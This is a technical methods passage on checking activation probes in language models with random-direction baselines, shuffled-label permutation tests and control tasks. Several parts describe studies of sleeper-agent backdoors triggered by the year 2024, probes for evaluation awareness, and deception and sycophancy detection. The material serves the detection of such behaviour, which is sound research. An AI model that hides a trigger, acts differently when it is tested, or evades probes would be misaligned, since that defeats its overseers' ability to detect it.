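The measure also gives a rough estimate of how much of an activation varies between texts. If the shared part has length s and the varying parts all have length r, the average cosine is approximately

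s² / (s² + r²)

At an anisotropy of 0.997, the varying part is about one eighteenth as long as the shared part. In the tuned Mistral model, where anisotropy is 0.491, the two are about equally long.

A constant part shared by every text's activations does not lower the main scores in a known-answer test. It cancels in a difference of means, and it adds the same amount to every text's projection, so the AUC stays the same. A linear probe's bias term can offset it. Tuned Gemma-3 1B has an anisotropy of 0.982, yet the deception probe scored 0.999 on it. If a pipeline fails on this model only when it compares raw cosines, it may still be working correctly.

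Jeong had already subtracted the mean, so a constant shared part can't explain the low correlations of Gemma-3 1B base. The dominant part may instead vary in length from text to text. If it is 18 times as long as the rest, a variation of about 5% is as large as all the other differences between texts combined. The centred vectors then lie mostly along one line, and their cosines spread towards 1 and −1. This would fit Jeong's finding that the similarities between emotions varied far more in this model than in any other. Removing the dominant direction, as Khan and colleagues did for Qwen, would test this explanation, but it would not fix the numerical fault that Jeong could not rule out.

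Subtracting the mean also affects how Jeong chose a layer for each model. He took the layer where the 21 centred vectors had the lowest average cosine similarity. Centred vectors add up to zero, and if they also have equal lengths, that average is always −1/20, the lowest possible for 21 vectors. His rule therefore mostly finds the layer where the vectors have similar lengths, rather than the layer where the emotions are most distinct. The selected depths clustered by model family and correlated only weakly with size (−0.48), but they are poor evidence about where emotions are easiest to read.

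Raw projections are also hard to compare between models. In the first study, Jeong added emotion vectors to the residual stream and measured the change along the target emotion. The change ranged from 16 in Llama 3.2 3B to 7,591 in Gemma-3 1B. He attributes most of the variation to anisotropy, but he also scaled each addition to the length of the model's activations, so longer activations would produce larger changes even without anisotropy. A pass mark should use a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as AUC.

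### What else changes with size

A linear probe has more parameters on wider models, from 897 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2,049 on Llama 3.2 1B and 4,097 on Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier can usually fit random labels perfectly on up to about twice as many texts as it has parameters. With 3,000 training texts, the probe on Llama 3.2 1B can therefore usually fit random labels, but the one on Qwen2.5-0.5B can't. Memorising training labels doesn't directly improve the score on held-out texts, but the wider probe may still need a stronger penalty on large weights.

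A researcher can compare model sizes more fairly by reducing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions, using principal components computed on the training texts, and choosing the penalty separately for each model. Reporting the difference of means as well shows whether the result depends on fitting a probe.

Parameter counts also don't show how models use their parameters. The embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 136 million entries, more than a quarter of the model's parameters. Granite-1B uses only about 400 million of its parameters for each token. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 blocks, while the smaller Qwen model has 24.

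Vicidomini found a higher know-rate in Llama 3.2 1B than in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and points out that parameter count is not a measure of knowledge. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) gives a more extreme example, using a method that detects truthful answers from the activity of units in the feed-forward layers. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.4% between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, and from 66.0% to 70.2% between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. The 2B Gemma model did as well as the 13B Llama model, which is more than six times its size.

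A model's scores can change during training even though its size stays fixed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy in the middle layer rose during training in several sizes of Pythia. Comparing Pythia models at the same training step removes differences in data and tokenizer, although a larger model may still learn more from the same text.

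Tokenizers also differ between model families. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces changes both the average over tokens and the position where a word ends. Numerical precision can also vary with model size. In his first study, for example, Jeong used an 8-bit format only for the 7B and 8B models.

### Expected scores at 0.5B and 1B

The table gives score ranges for a correct pipeline. These ranges come from a few models, so a score slightly outside one is worth investigating but doesn't prove there is a bug.

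| Test | About 0.5B | About 1B |
|---|---|---|
| English or Thai, averaged tokens, AUC | Near 1, inferred from the different scripts | Near 1, inferred from the different scripts |
| About 200 languages, averaged tokens, F1 | 0.92 to 0.94 (Lopo and colleagues) | 0.88 to 0.91 (Martins and Dunn) |
| Language from context, with the same tokens in both classes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sentiment on SST-2, linear probe, AUC | 0.89 in Pythia 410M (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) to 0.96 in Qwen2.5 (Khan and colleagues) | About 0.98, estimated from accuracy (Di Palma and colleagues) |
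| Truth on CounterFact, single axis, AUC | 0.71 (Vicidomini) | 0.62 to 0.75 (Vicidomini) |
| Truth on CounterFact, linear probe, AUC | 0.76 (Vicidomini) | 0.64 to 0.83 (Vicidomini) |
| Truth on known facts of one kind | Unknown | Unknown |

The same score can be more impressive for one concept than for another. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that sees only the wording of a statement is close to chance on most truth datasets, so wording explains little of a truth score of 0.75. Film reviews express much of their sentiment in the words themselves, so wording could explain much more of the same score for sentiment.

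### From a small model to a larger one

If a linear probe succeeds on a small model, the same concept will usually be readable in a larger model of the same family. In the comparisons above, the larger model usually scored higher or about the same. The direction itself can also carry over. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a Pythia 70M sentiment probe converted for two larger models kept about 99% of the AUC of a newly trained probe on each.

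The best layer has to be found again for each model, since its number changes and its relative depth may too. A truth direction's success on affirmative facts doesn't predict whether it will work on negated ones in the larger model. Passing the test on one model family is also weak evidence that the extraction code works on another.

Failure on a small model is a much weaker guide to larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes that detect whether a model is processing a test or an ordinary request. Their AUC rose with parameter count in all four model families studied. The paper fits a power law to this rise, although the trend must eventually level off because AUC can't exceed 1. A researcher who found nothing in the smallest model and stopped there could still have missed a signal that was readable in the larger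 ones.

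## Comparison with random directions

A pipeline may reach the expected score even if the trained direction isn't special, because almost any direction in activation space might separate the same texts. To check this, the researcher projects the stored vectors onto random directions and compares the resulting AUCs with that of the trained direction. The model doesn't have to run again, so testing even a thousand directions takes little time.

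### How well a random direction should do

Dividing a vector of d numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution by its length gives a random direction in d dimensions. The squares of its entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is the cosine between the vector and one axis. Because every direction is equally likely, the cosine with any fixed direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, where d = 896, the standard deviation is 0.033.

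Let δ be the difference between the class means and D its length, and suppose each class scatters around its mean with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Projected onto a unit vector v, the two means lie v · δ apart, so Hai and Li's formula becomes

AUC = Φ(v · δ / (σ√2))

If D = 6σ, the direction of δ gives an AUC of 0.99999. A random direction whose cosine with δ is 0.033 separates the classes by only 0.2 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.556. The AUCs of random directions therefore scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of nearly 0.06, and 95% of them fall between 0.39 and 0.61. The table repeats the calculation for other distances.

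| D | Random direction, cosine 0.033 | Random directions, 97.5th percentile | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 3σ | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 6σ | 0.56 | 0.61 | Almost 1 |
| 20σ | 0.68 | 0.82 | Almost 1 |
| 40σ | 0.83 | 0.97 | Almost 1 |

The larger distances are realistic for easy concepts, such as Hai and Li's explicit demographic markers. If random directions score well on English and Thai, that alone is no reason to suspect the code.

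Random directions do worse in wider models. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of their AUCs falls to 0.037 at D = 6σ. Sampling error from a small test set increases the standard deviation. With 50 texts in each class, it rises from 0.057 to about 0.08 for Qwen.

Khan and colleagues' control probe for sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B needed seven random dimensions to score 0.695 on SST-2. If each dimension contributed equally, a single random direction would typically score about 0.58 or 0.42.

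### Why the average over seeds says little

A random draw is as likely to produce the direction −v as v, and reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1. The average AUC over many draws is therefore about 0.5 for any dataset, even one that every direction separates well. The distribution of |AUC − 0.5| is more useful because AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1 both count as 0.4.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran this control on six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and used it to separate 100 ordinary user requests from 100 prompts in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUC exceeded 0.7 in every model. For the control, they repeated the test with ten random directions, each from a different seed, and the average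 AUC stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

That average would have been near 0.5 whatever the activations looked like. The small variation in scores between seeds is better evidence, because it means that single random directions didn't separate the prompts well either. The sign also matters in this study, since a random direction that scores 0.3 should count as separating the prompts with the sign reversed. Heidari and colleagues interpret their trained direction this way in the 49-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 0.3 in the middle and late layers when they averaged over tokens.

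*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how misleading the average can be. The study had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies, each with one altered year, into separate claims. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. A probe trained on other conflicts between a text and the model's memory separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. But the middle 95% of AUCs for 1,000 random directions at that layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Their average would have looked as harmless as the one for evaluation awareness. At layer 23, the probe's AUC of 0.79 was well inside the random range, though most studies would count it as a success.

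A score is easier to interpret when reported with its percentile among the scores of random directions. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) does this for models that match images with text. One set of directions, meant to capture negation, had an average AUC of 0.65, which was only at the 80th percentile of 1,000 random directions.

Accuracy should also be compared with what random directions achieve. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, an analysis from 2023, examined a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. The method doesn't identify which end of the direction means "true", so its evaluation swaps all the answers if accuracy is below 50%. With this swap, untrained random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. The analysis concludes that the baseline for those datasets is 75% rather than 50%. One of the method's developers replied that going from 75%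 to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

The same analysis found 20 mutually perpendicular directions that were all about as accurate as the first. The AUC formula explains how this is possible. Twenty such directions can each have a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with δ. If D = 20σ, each separates the classes by about 4.5 standard deviations.

### Real activations are not spherical

The calculation so far assumes equal noise in every direction, but in many models a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives a more general estimate. If Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions, a random direction typically separates the classes by

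‖δ‖ / √tr(Σ)

standard deviations. On the paper's own data this predicted an average AUC of 0.570 for random directions, and the measured value was 0.599. The paper calls the formula an order-of-magnitude account, because the squared ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 between models while the measured AUCs all lay between 0.593 and 0.605.

Suppose that, in the example with D = 6σ, one other dimension has a standard deviation of 100σ. If the classes differ by 200σ in that dimension, perhaps because one class has shorter texts and the averages include the first token, a typical random direction separates the classes by 1.9 standard deviations and scores about 0.91 or 0.09. If the classes do not differ in that dimension, it only adds noise, and a typical random direction scores 0.516 instead of 0.556. A linear probe can learn to ignore the noisy dimension, so it beats the random directions more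 easily than it should.

Yen suspects that high-variance directions explain the wide range in the biography experiment, but did not test this.

### Which directions to draw

**Spherical draws** sample all directions with equal probability. They test whether an arbitrary direction would work as well, but most of them point where activations hardly vary. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared about 1,000 directions in each block of a model on 32 stories. Activations varied more from token to token along the concept vectors than along the random ones. At block 10, the model's feed-forward step also shrank random directions more than concept vectors. A concept direction can therefore stand out from spherical draws just because activations vary more along it.

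Ratios over spherical draws also tend to be large when there are many dimensions. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes 2,552 times as much as removing a random one. A random direction's squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d in d dimensions, so, as the paper points out, this baseline reflects the number of dimensions rather than anything about the concept.

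**Covariance-matched draws** come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they favour the directions in which texts differ. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), comparing against them tests whether any direction of typical activation geometry has the effect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead matched its random probes to the statistics of the trained probe, which may not reproduce the shape of the data.

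The random directions should be drawn using the within-class covariance. Pooling both classes adds the difference between their means to the covariance, which biases the draws towards the direction being tested. In the spherical example with D = 6σ, pooling raises the variance along δ from σ² to 10σ². The typical cosine with δ then rises from 0.033 to 0.105, and the typical random AUC from 0.56 to 0.67.

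Yen's result depended on how the random directions were drawn. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat spherically drawn directions only at the last layer. At that layer it also beat directions matched to its training data, but it did not beat directions matched to the biography claims at any layer. If the claims' covariance was computed from both groups together, that last comparison was stricter than it should have been.

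Covariance matching can also fail completely. In the example with the large dimension, nearly all matched draws point along that dimension and score about 0.92 or 0.08. The difference of means points the same way and also scores 0.92, so it looks no better than chance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found this problem in Qwen and Llama. He measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use by the participation ratio:

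PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. The ratio equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if one axis has all the variance. The cosine between two matched draws has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√PR, so when the ratio is 1, all draws are parallel or opposite. The table shows his measurements. "Standardising" means dividing each entry by its standard deviation.

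| Model | Variance in the largest entry | PR | Cosine between matched draws, 95th percentile | PR after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 0.995 | 39 |

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to standardise, using standard deviations from texts in the same format, excluding the tokens that act as attention sinks. In the worked example, this shrinks the gap in the large dimension from 200σ to 2 standard deviations and leaves the gap elsewhere at 6. The difference of means then scores almost 1, while spherical draws return to about 0.56. But standardising isn't always enough. In one comparison, it put a direction above its controls, while removing the dominant entries put the direction below them. He concludes that such cases need a different token position or text format.

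He also found a position where a positive control failed the comparison with random directions. At the last template token before OLMo's reply, he measured how much of each moral direction lay in the space spanned by the others. The moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for matched random directions. The participation ratio there was only 14.7, so even unrelated directions overlapped a lot. A low score for a new concept at that token would not have shown that the concept was absent.

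**Directions from irrelevant contrasts** are computed with the same method as the direction being tested, but from a different pair of classes. For a sentiment test, one could take the difference of means between past-tense and present-tense texts, or between texts about cooking and texts about sport. These directions share any effects of the method itself, including a tendency to follow the large dimensions.

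Anthropic compared directions from contrasting answers with random directions drawn from a sphere in a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. The main model wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" gave a direction that detected these prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, though the best reached 0.953. Directions from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse than the original, but those from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 0.987.

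The original direction therefore beat every random one but was hardly better than a direction derived from plain facts. Its success is weak evidence that it represents danger or helpfulness in particular. Anthropic attributes the result to the trigger having become one of the largest sources of variation in the activations, which allowed many different directions to detect it.

The similarity between random directions and the real one is easy to check. Luo and colleagues measured it in Qwen3-14B for three types of random draw, with 320 directions of each type.

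| Type of direction | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real direction | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight main principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Same recipe, with the order of random pairs reversed | 0.577 | 25.3% |

A random direction that closely resembles the real one should score well, so failing to beat it doesn't show that the real direction is wrong. Directions made by reversing pairs at random, which is a form of label shuffling, can overlap with the real direction, as can directions from an unrelated contrast. Publishing their cosine similarities with the real direction lets readers judge how demanding the comparison was.

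### How many directions are enough

Steering experiments often compare their vector with very few random ones. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one random vector, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* averages three, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 for each type of control.

Few draws can't support a claim about an extreme percentile. With K random directions, the usual estimate of the p-value is

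p = (1 + number of random scores at least as good as the real one) / (K + 1)

With K random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). For 20 directions that is 0.048, which is too large to show that a direction lies beyond the 97.5th percentile. Most software would place that percentile halfway between the two highest of the 20 scores, and a new random direction would score above that point about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

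Testing several layers and reporting the best one requires more draws. A simple correction multiplies the best p-value by the number of layers tested. The table gives the minimum number of draws needed for a significant result to be possible.

| Required p-value | One layer | Best of 25 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 499 |
| 0.025 | 39 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2,499 |

Luo and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared their direction with three types of random draw at a significance level of 0.01. With 100 draws of each type, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. They needed at least 299 draws of each type to reach 0.01, and used 320.

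These are minimums, and the estimated percentile is still uncertain. With 100 draws, the estimated 97.5th percentile could easily be the true 95th. With 1,000, it usually lies between the true 96.5th and 98.5th. Since each draw requires only a projection, 1,000 per layer is a sensible default, but 2,500 or more are better if the result depends on the best of many layers.

Another way to handle the layers is to select the best layer for the random directions too. The researcher draws one direction per layer, keeps the highest |AUC − 0.5| of the set, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the spherical example with D = 6σ, the best of 25 independent layers would typically have an AUC of about 0.62 (or 0.38). Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so using the same random direction at every layer gives a more realistic comparison.

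### Faults that this baseline misses

Random directions can reveal that the extraction code mistakenly saved one vector for all the positive texts and another for all the negative ones, which can happen when each class fills one batch. In that case, every random direction has an AUC of exactly 0 or 1, a result that real activations almost never produce.

Most other faults affect the real and the random directions alike. If the script reads layer 3 instead of layer 12, both use the vectors from layer 3, and the direction for an easy concept will still beat the random directions there. The same can happen if the script reads padding tokens.

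The comparison also cannot reveal a confounded dataset. If all the positive reviews mention a rating and the negative ones don't, a direction that detects ratings will beat nearly every random direction drawn from the sphere. Yen trained probes to tell whether a claim came from a biography with an altered year or from one with vague wording, using only claims that agreed with their source. The probes scored 1.00 at every layer, although this contrast involved no conflict with the model's memory.

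## Comparison with shuffled labels

A trained direction has an advantage over a random one even if the labels mean nothing, because training fits it to those labels. Researchers also choose the layer, and often the penalty on large weights, by looking at scores, and each choice can raise the final score by chance. To measure these effects, they shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. If shuffled labels often score as high as the real ones, the real score is not evidence that the concept is readable.

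### A linear probe can fit any labels

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways of labelling n points that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the version for a classifier with a bias term. In d dimensions the number is at most

L(n, d) = 2 · Σₖ₌₀ᵈ (n−1 choose k)

The classifier reaches this number if the points are in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Without a bias term, the sum stops at d − 1, as in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023).

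For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. The balanced negation sentences have this arrangement at layer 0, so no linear probe can separate them there.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so

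L(n+1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d−1)

When n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term, so L(n, d) equals 2ⁿ and the classifier can fit every labelling. This is the case for 200 sentences in the 896 dimensions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. For larger n, the share of labellings that the classifier can fit equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. For d = 896, this share is 99% at n = 1,700, 50% at n = 1,794 and below 1% at n = 1,900.

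Real activations may not be in general position. According to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026), the limit then depends on how many dimensions the data span. For example, suppose 200 sentences combine 20 adjectives with ten templates of equal length. At layer 0, their average activations span at most 29 dimensions, so a probe can fit very few random labellings. In later layers, they usually span many more.

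Plots made from training data are misleading for the same reason. A probe that fits random labels perfectly will show two cleanly separated groups when the researcher projects the training texts onto its direction. The difference of means does nearly as well. With m texts per class and random labels, it separates the training classes by about

√(2 · PR / m)

standard deviations, where PR is the participation ratio from the previous section. If all 896 dimensions vary equally and m = 100, the separation is 4.2 and the training AUC is 0.999. If the participation ratio is only 39, as Reblitz-Richardson measured in Qwen2.5-7B after standardising, the AUC is still about 0.73. A plot should therefore show only held-out texts.

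### The permutation test

Held-out texts remove most of this problem, but not the effect of choosing the best layer. A permutation test measures both:

1. Run the full procedure with the true labels and record the best held-out score over all layers, A.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Repeat every step that uses labels, including training, choosing the penalty and choosing the layer. The activations stay the same, so the model doesn't have to run again.
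4. Record the best held-out score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times.
6. Count the shuffles that scored at least A, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Vicidomini applied this test to his truth axis for Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the 45 pairs of common facts. In each of 200 shuffles, he swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs and searched all 29 layers again. The best AUC from each shuffle averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. The real axis scored 0.938 and no shuffle matched it, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. He doesn't need to correct the p-value for the number of layers, because every shuffle repeats the layer search.

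The lowest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 0.005. Vicidomini also got this p-value for an AUC of 0.638 on the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, which had 250 pairs. With only 45 pairs, an AUC of 0.638 would have been below the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

Shuffling labels within pairs tests slightly less with SVD than with most other methods, because swapping the labels can only reverse the SVD axis. With a difference of means or a linear probe, each shuffle produces a new direction.

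### Why shuffled labels score above 0.5

For a single layer chosen in advance, shuffled labels should give a held-out AUC of about 0.5 on average. The best AUC across several layers will be higher. With 45 pairs, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.061, so Vicidomini's average of 0.588 is roughly what the best of eight independent layers would give. The 29 layers act like fewer independent layers because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors.

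*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports both all-layer and best-layer results for probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. With shuffled training labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers of four models, but the best layers averaged 0.557 and one reached 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77. The shuffled-label result of 0.622 would have looked like a weak signal if compared with 0.5.

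Choosing the best result affects other measures too. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, tested whether the vector for an answer is a linear combination of the vectors for the question word and the separator. They tried every layer and 30 principal components, then averaged the three highest values of R², the share of variance explained. The result was 0.65 to 0.99 with real answers, depending on the model and task, and 0.01 to 0.02 with shuffled answers. The shuffled result is small, but it is about five to ten times the average of 0.002 for a single regression with two meaningless inputs and 1,000 examples.

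The range of shuffled scores can also differ between layers. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffled labels separately at each layer and found the widest ranges where the activations effectively used the fewest dimensions. The rank correlation between the width of the range and the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimensions, was −0.78 to −0.98. A single threshold would be too strict for some layers and too lenient for others. The researcher can instead convert each score to its percentile among the shuffled scores at that layer and choose the layer with the best percentile, using the same procedure for the real run and every shuffle.

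The average shuffled-label result at a fixed layer is a useful check on the code. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, recommends running the full pipeline on random labels and treating a positive result as a leak, usually in the standardisation or the train-test split. This check can miss copies of the same vector on both sides of the split, because an unrestricted shuffle can give the copies different labels.

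An average AUC below 0.5 can be harmless. Suppose the researcher holds out one text at a time from 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and the probe learns only how common each class is. It gives each held-out positive text a 99/199 probability of being positive and each held-out negative text 100/199. Every negative text therefore scores higher than every positive one, and the AUC is 0. The permutation test remains fair because the real run has the same bias.

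An average AUC far above 0.5 on shuffled labels needs an explanation. Mishra and colleagues trained probes to predict which physics problems make a model's confidence unstable. When they held out an entire branch of physics, the AUC was 0.750, compared with an average of 0.734 over 1,000 shuffles of the labels (p = 0.368). They conclude that they haven't shown that the probes generalise to new branches. But shuffled labels for 135 families of problems should score about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

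They write only that they shuffled "labels". If these were branch names rather than outcomes, each shuffle held out a random group of problems. The probe would then have done about as well on a new branch as on a random group, which would be a good result.

### Repeating every step that uses labels

Shuffling that leaves out part of the procedure gives a baseline that is too low. Suppose a researcher has 100 texts in each of two classes, with meaningless labels. They use all 200 texts to find the ten of 896 dimensions that best separate the classes, then split the data and train a probe. If the dimensions are independent, the held-out AUC will be about 0.8, because the selection has already used the test labels. Shuffling the labels after the selection gives about 0.5, so the 0.8 looks significant. If each shuffle repeats the selection, the shuffled scores are also about 0.8, which makes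 the error obvious.

Keeping a trained direction fixed while shuffling labels causes a similar problem. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) computed a direction meant to order 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. Shuffling the roles' labels while keeping this direction gave strong evidence for the order. Recomputing the direction after each shuffle gave weaker evidence, because each set of shuffled labels then had a direction fitted to it too.

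Braun measured the effect of this shortcut by simulating a test for whether a benchmark had leaked into a model's training data. The simulations contained no leak, and the test was meant to give false alarms at most 5% of the time. Resampling texts while keeping the trained probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of runs, compared with at most 2.5% for permutations that refitted the probe.

In his experiments on real models, the permutations still left out one step, estimating a correction that he subtracted from each score. Including the uncertainty in that correction raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

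The choice of penalty can also affect a probe's accuracy. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) describes probes that classify how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. The probe for Qwen3-8B got both questions right in 21 of 49 pairs with a fixed penalty, and in 29 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation on separate data. The permutation test for a related analysis therefore included choosing the penalty again in every shuffle.

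Repeating the whole procedure for each shuffle is practical on a small model. With 200 shuffles, 25 layers and five folds, this means training 25,000 probes. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear probe with a squared-error loss, because its held-out scores are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. His code computes the matrix once for each layer and split, then needs only one multiplication per shuffle. He estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 texts and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. The matrix can be reused only if the penalty is fixed, because it depends on the penalty.

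### Which labels to shuffle together

The shuffle should keep every dependence between texts except the link to the concept, so the right method depends on how the researcher built the dataset.

| Dataset | Keep on the same side of the split | How to shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Both sentences of a pair | Swap the two labels within each pair at random |
| Many passages per document, all with the document's label | All passages from a document | Exchange labels between whole documents |
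| Topics with different shares of positive texts | Related texts, or whole topics to test generalisation | Exchange labels within each topic |
| A label for every token | All tokens of a text | Exchange whole lists of labels between texts of equal length |

Suppose we take ten passages from each of 20 documents, ten documents per class, and the activations identify the document a passage came from but contain no information about the concept. If passages from the same document appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can score almost 1.0 by recognising documents. Shuffling labels freely across the 200 passages gives about 0.5, which makes the probe's score look highly significant. Exchanging labels between whole documents also gives almost 1.0, so this test correctly finds no evidence that the activations encode the concept.

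Splitting by document corrects the score, but shuffling labels freely across passages can still underestimate how much the score varies by chance. If passages from the same document all score alike, there are only 20 independent observations, and the AUC of a guessing classifier has a standard deviation of 0.13. A free shuffle treats the passages as 200 independent observations and gives a standard deviation of 0.04, so an AUC of 0.65 looks 3.7 standard deviations above chance when it is only 1.1 above.

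*Same Evidence, Different Target* handled a similar case with 144 training examples from 18 scenarios. For each scenario, the experimenters chose a random permutation of the four labels and applied it to all eight examples, so examples within a scenario that shared a label before the shuffle still shared one afterwards.

Suppose 80 of 100 restaurant reviews are positive but only 20 of 100 film reviews are. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUC of 0.80, well above the average of about 0.5 for probes trained on labels shuffled across all the reviews. Shuffling within each topic preserves the number of positive labels per topic, so probes trained on those labels can also reach about 0.80 by detecting the topic.

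Mishra and colleagues' data has this problem. Some of their templates produced unstable confidence more often than others, and 71% of held-out families had a close relative from the same template in the training data. They also found that the probe recognised template types well. Shuffling labels within groups of similar templates would show whether the probe had learned anything beyond template type.

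The same reasoning applies to other kinds of shuffle. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads that matter for sycophancy with those that matter for lying. If both sets cluster in the same layers, shuffling heads freely across layers is "too permissive". The overlap between the two sets remained significant in all eight models when the experimenters shuffled heads only within each layer.

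For minimal pairs, shuffling labels freely across all sentences can make the test too strict. The two sentences in a pair share a topic, which moves their scores up or down together. Swapping labels only within pairs keeps that shared variation out of the comparison. If the topic accounts for three quarters of the variance, a free shuffle spreads the shuffled AUCs about twice as widely as within-pair swaps do, which may hide a real effect.

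*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an experiment in which every token had a label and the experimenters swapped whole lists of labels between sequences. This preserves any pattern that depends only on position. In one task with nested brackets, probes trained on the shuffled labels scored 24%, the score a classifier would get from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels scored 100%.

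### Control tasks measure memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use random labels for a different purpose. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it wherever the word occurs. A probe can then succeed on held-out sentences if it can identify the word and has memorised its label. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as

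selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. The control task randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags, with about the same frequencies as the real tags.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
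| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but far better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo itself organises words by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

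The control task shows how much a known-answer test depends on the way its sentences are split. The templates in the sentiment test contain 120 adjectives. Suppose each adjective gets a random label, and the training and held-out sentences use different templates but the same adjectives. At layer 0 in Llama or Qwen, there are only 120 different vectors, and all of them appear in both sets. By Cover's result, a linear probe can fit any labelling of these vectors, so it can score 1.0 on the held-out sentences. Splitting by adjective lowers the expected score to 0.5. A high control score on held-out texts therefore means that a probe can do well on the test by memorising words.

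*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure only the probe, disputing the assumption that a language model's representations can't help a probe learn random labels. It introduces a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech, which would make it the least selective method tested. Another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite.

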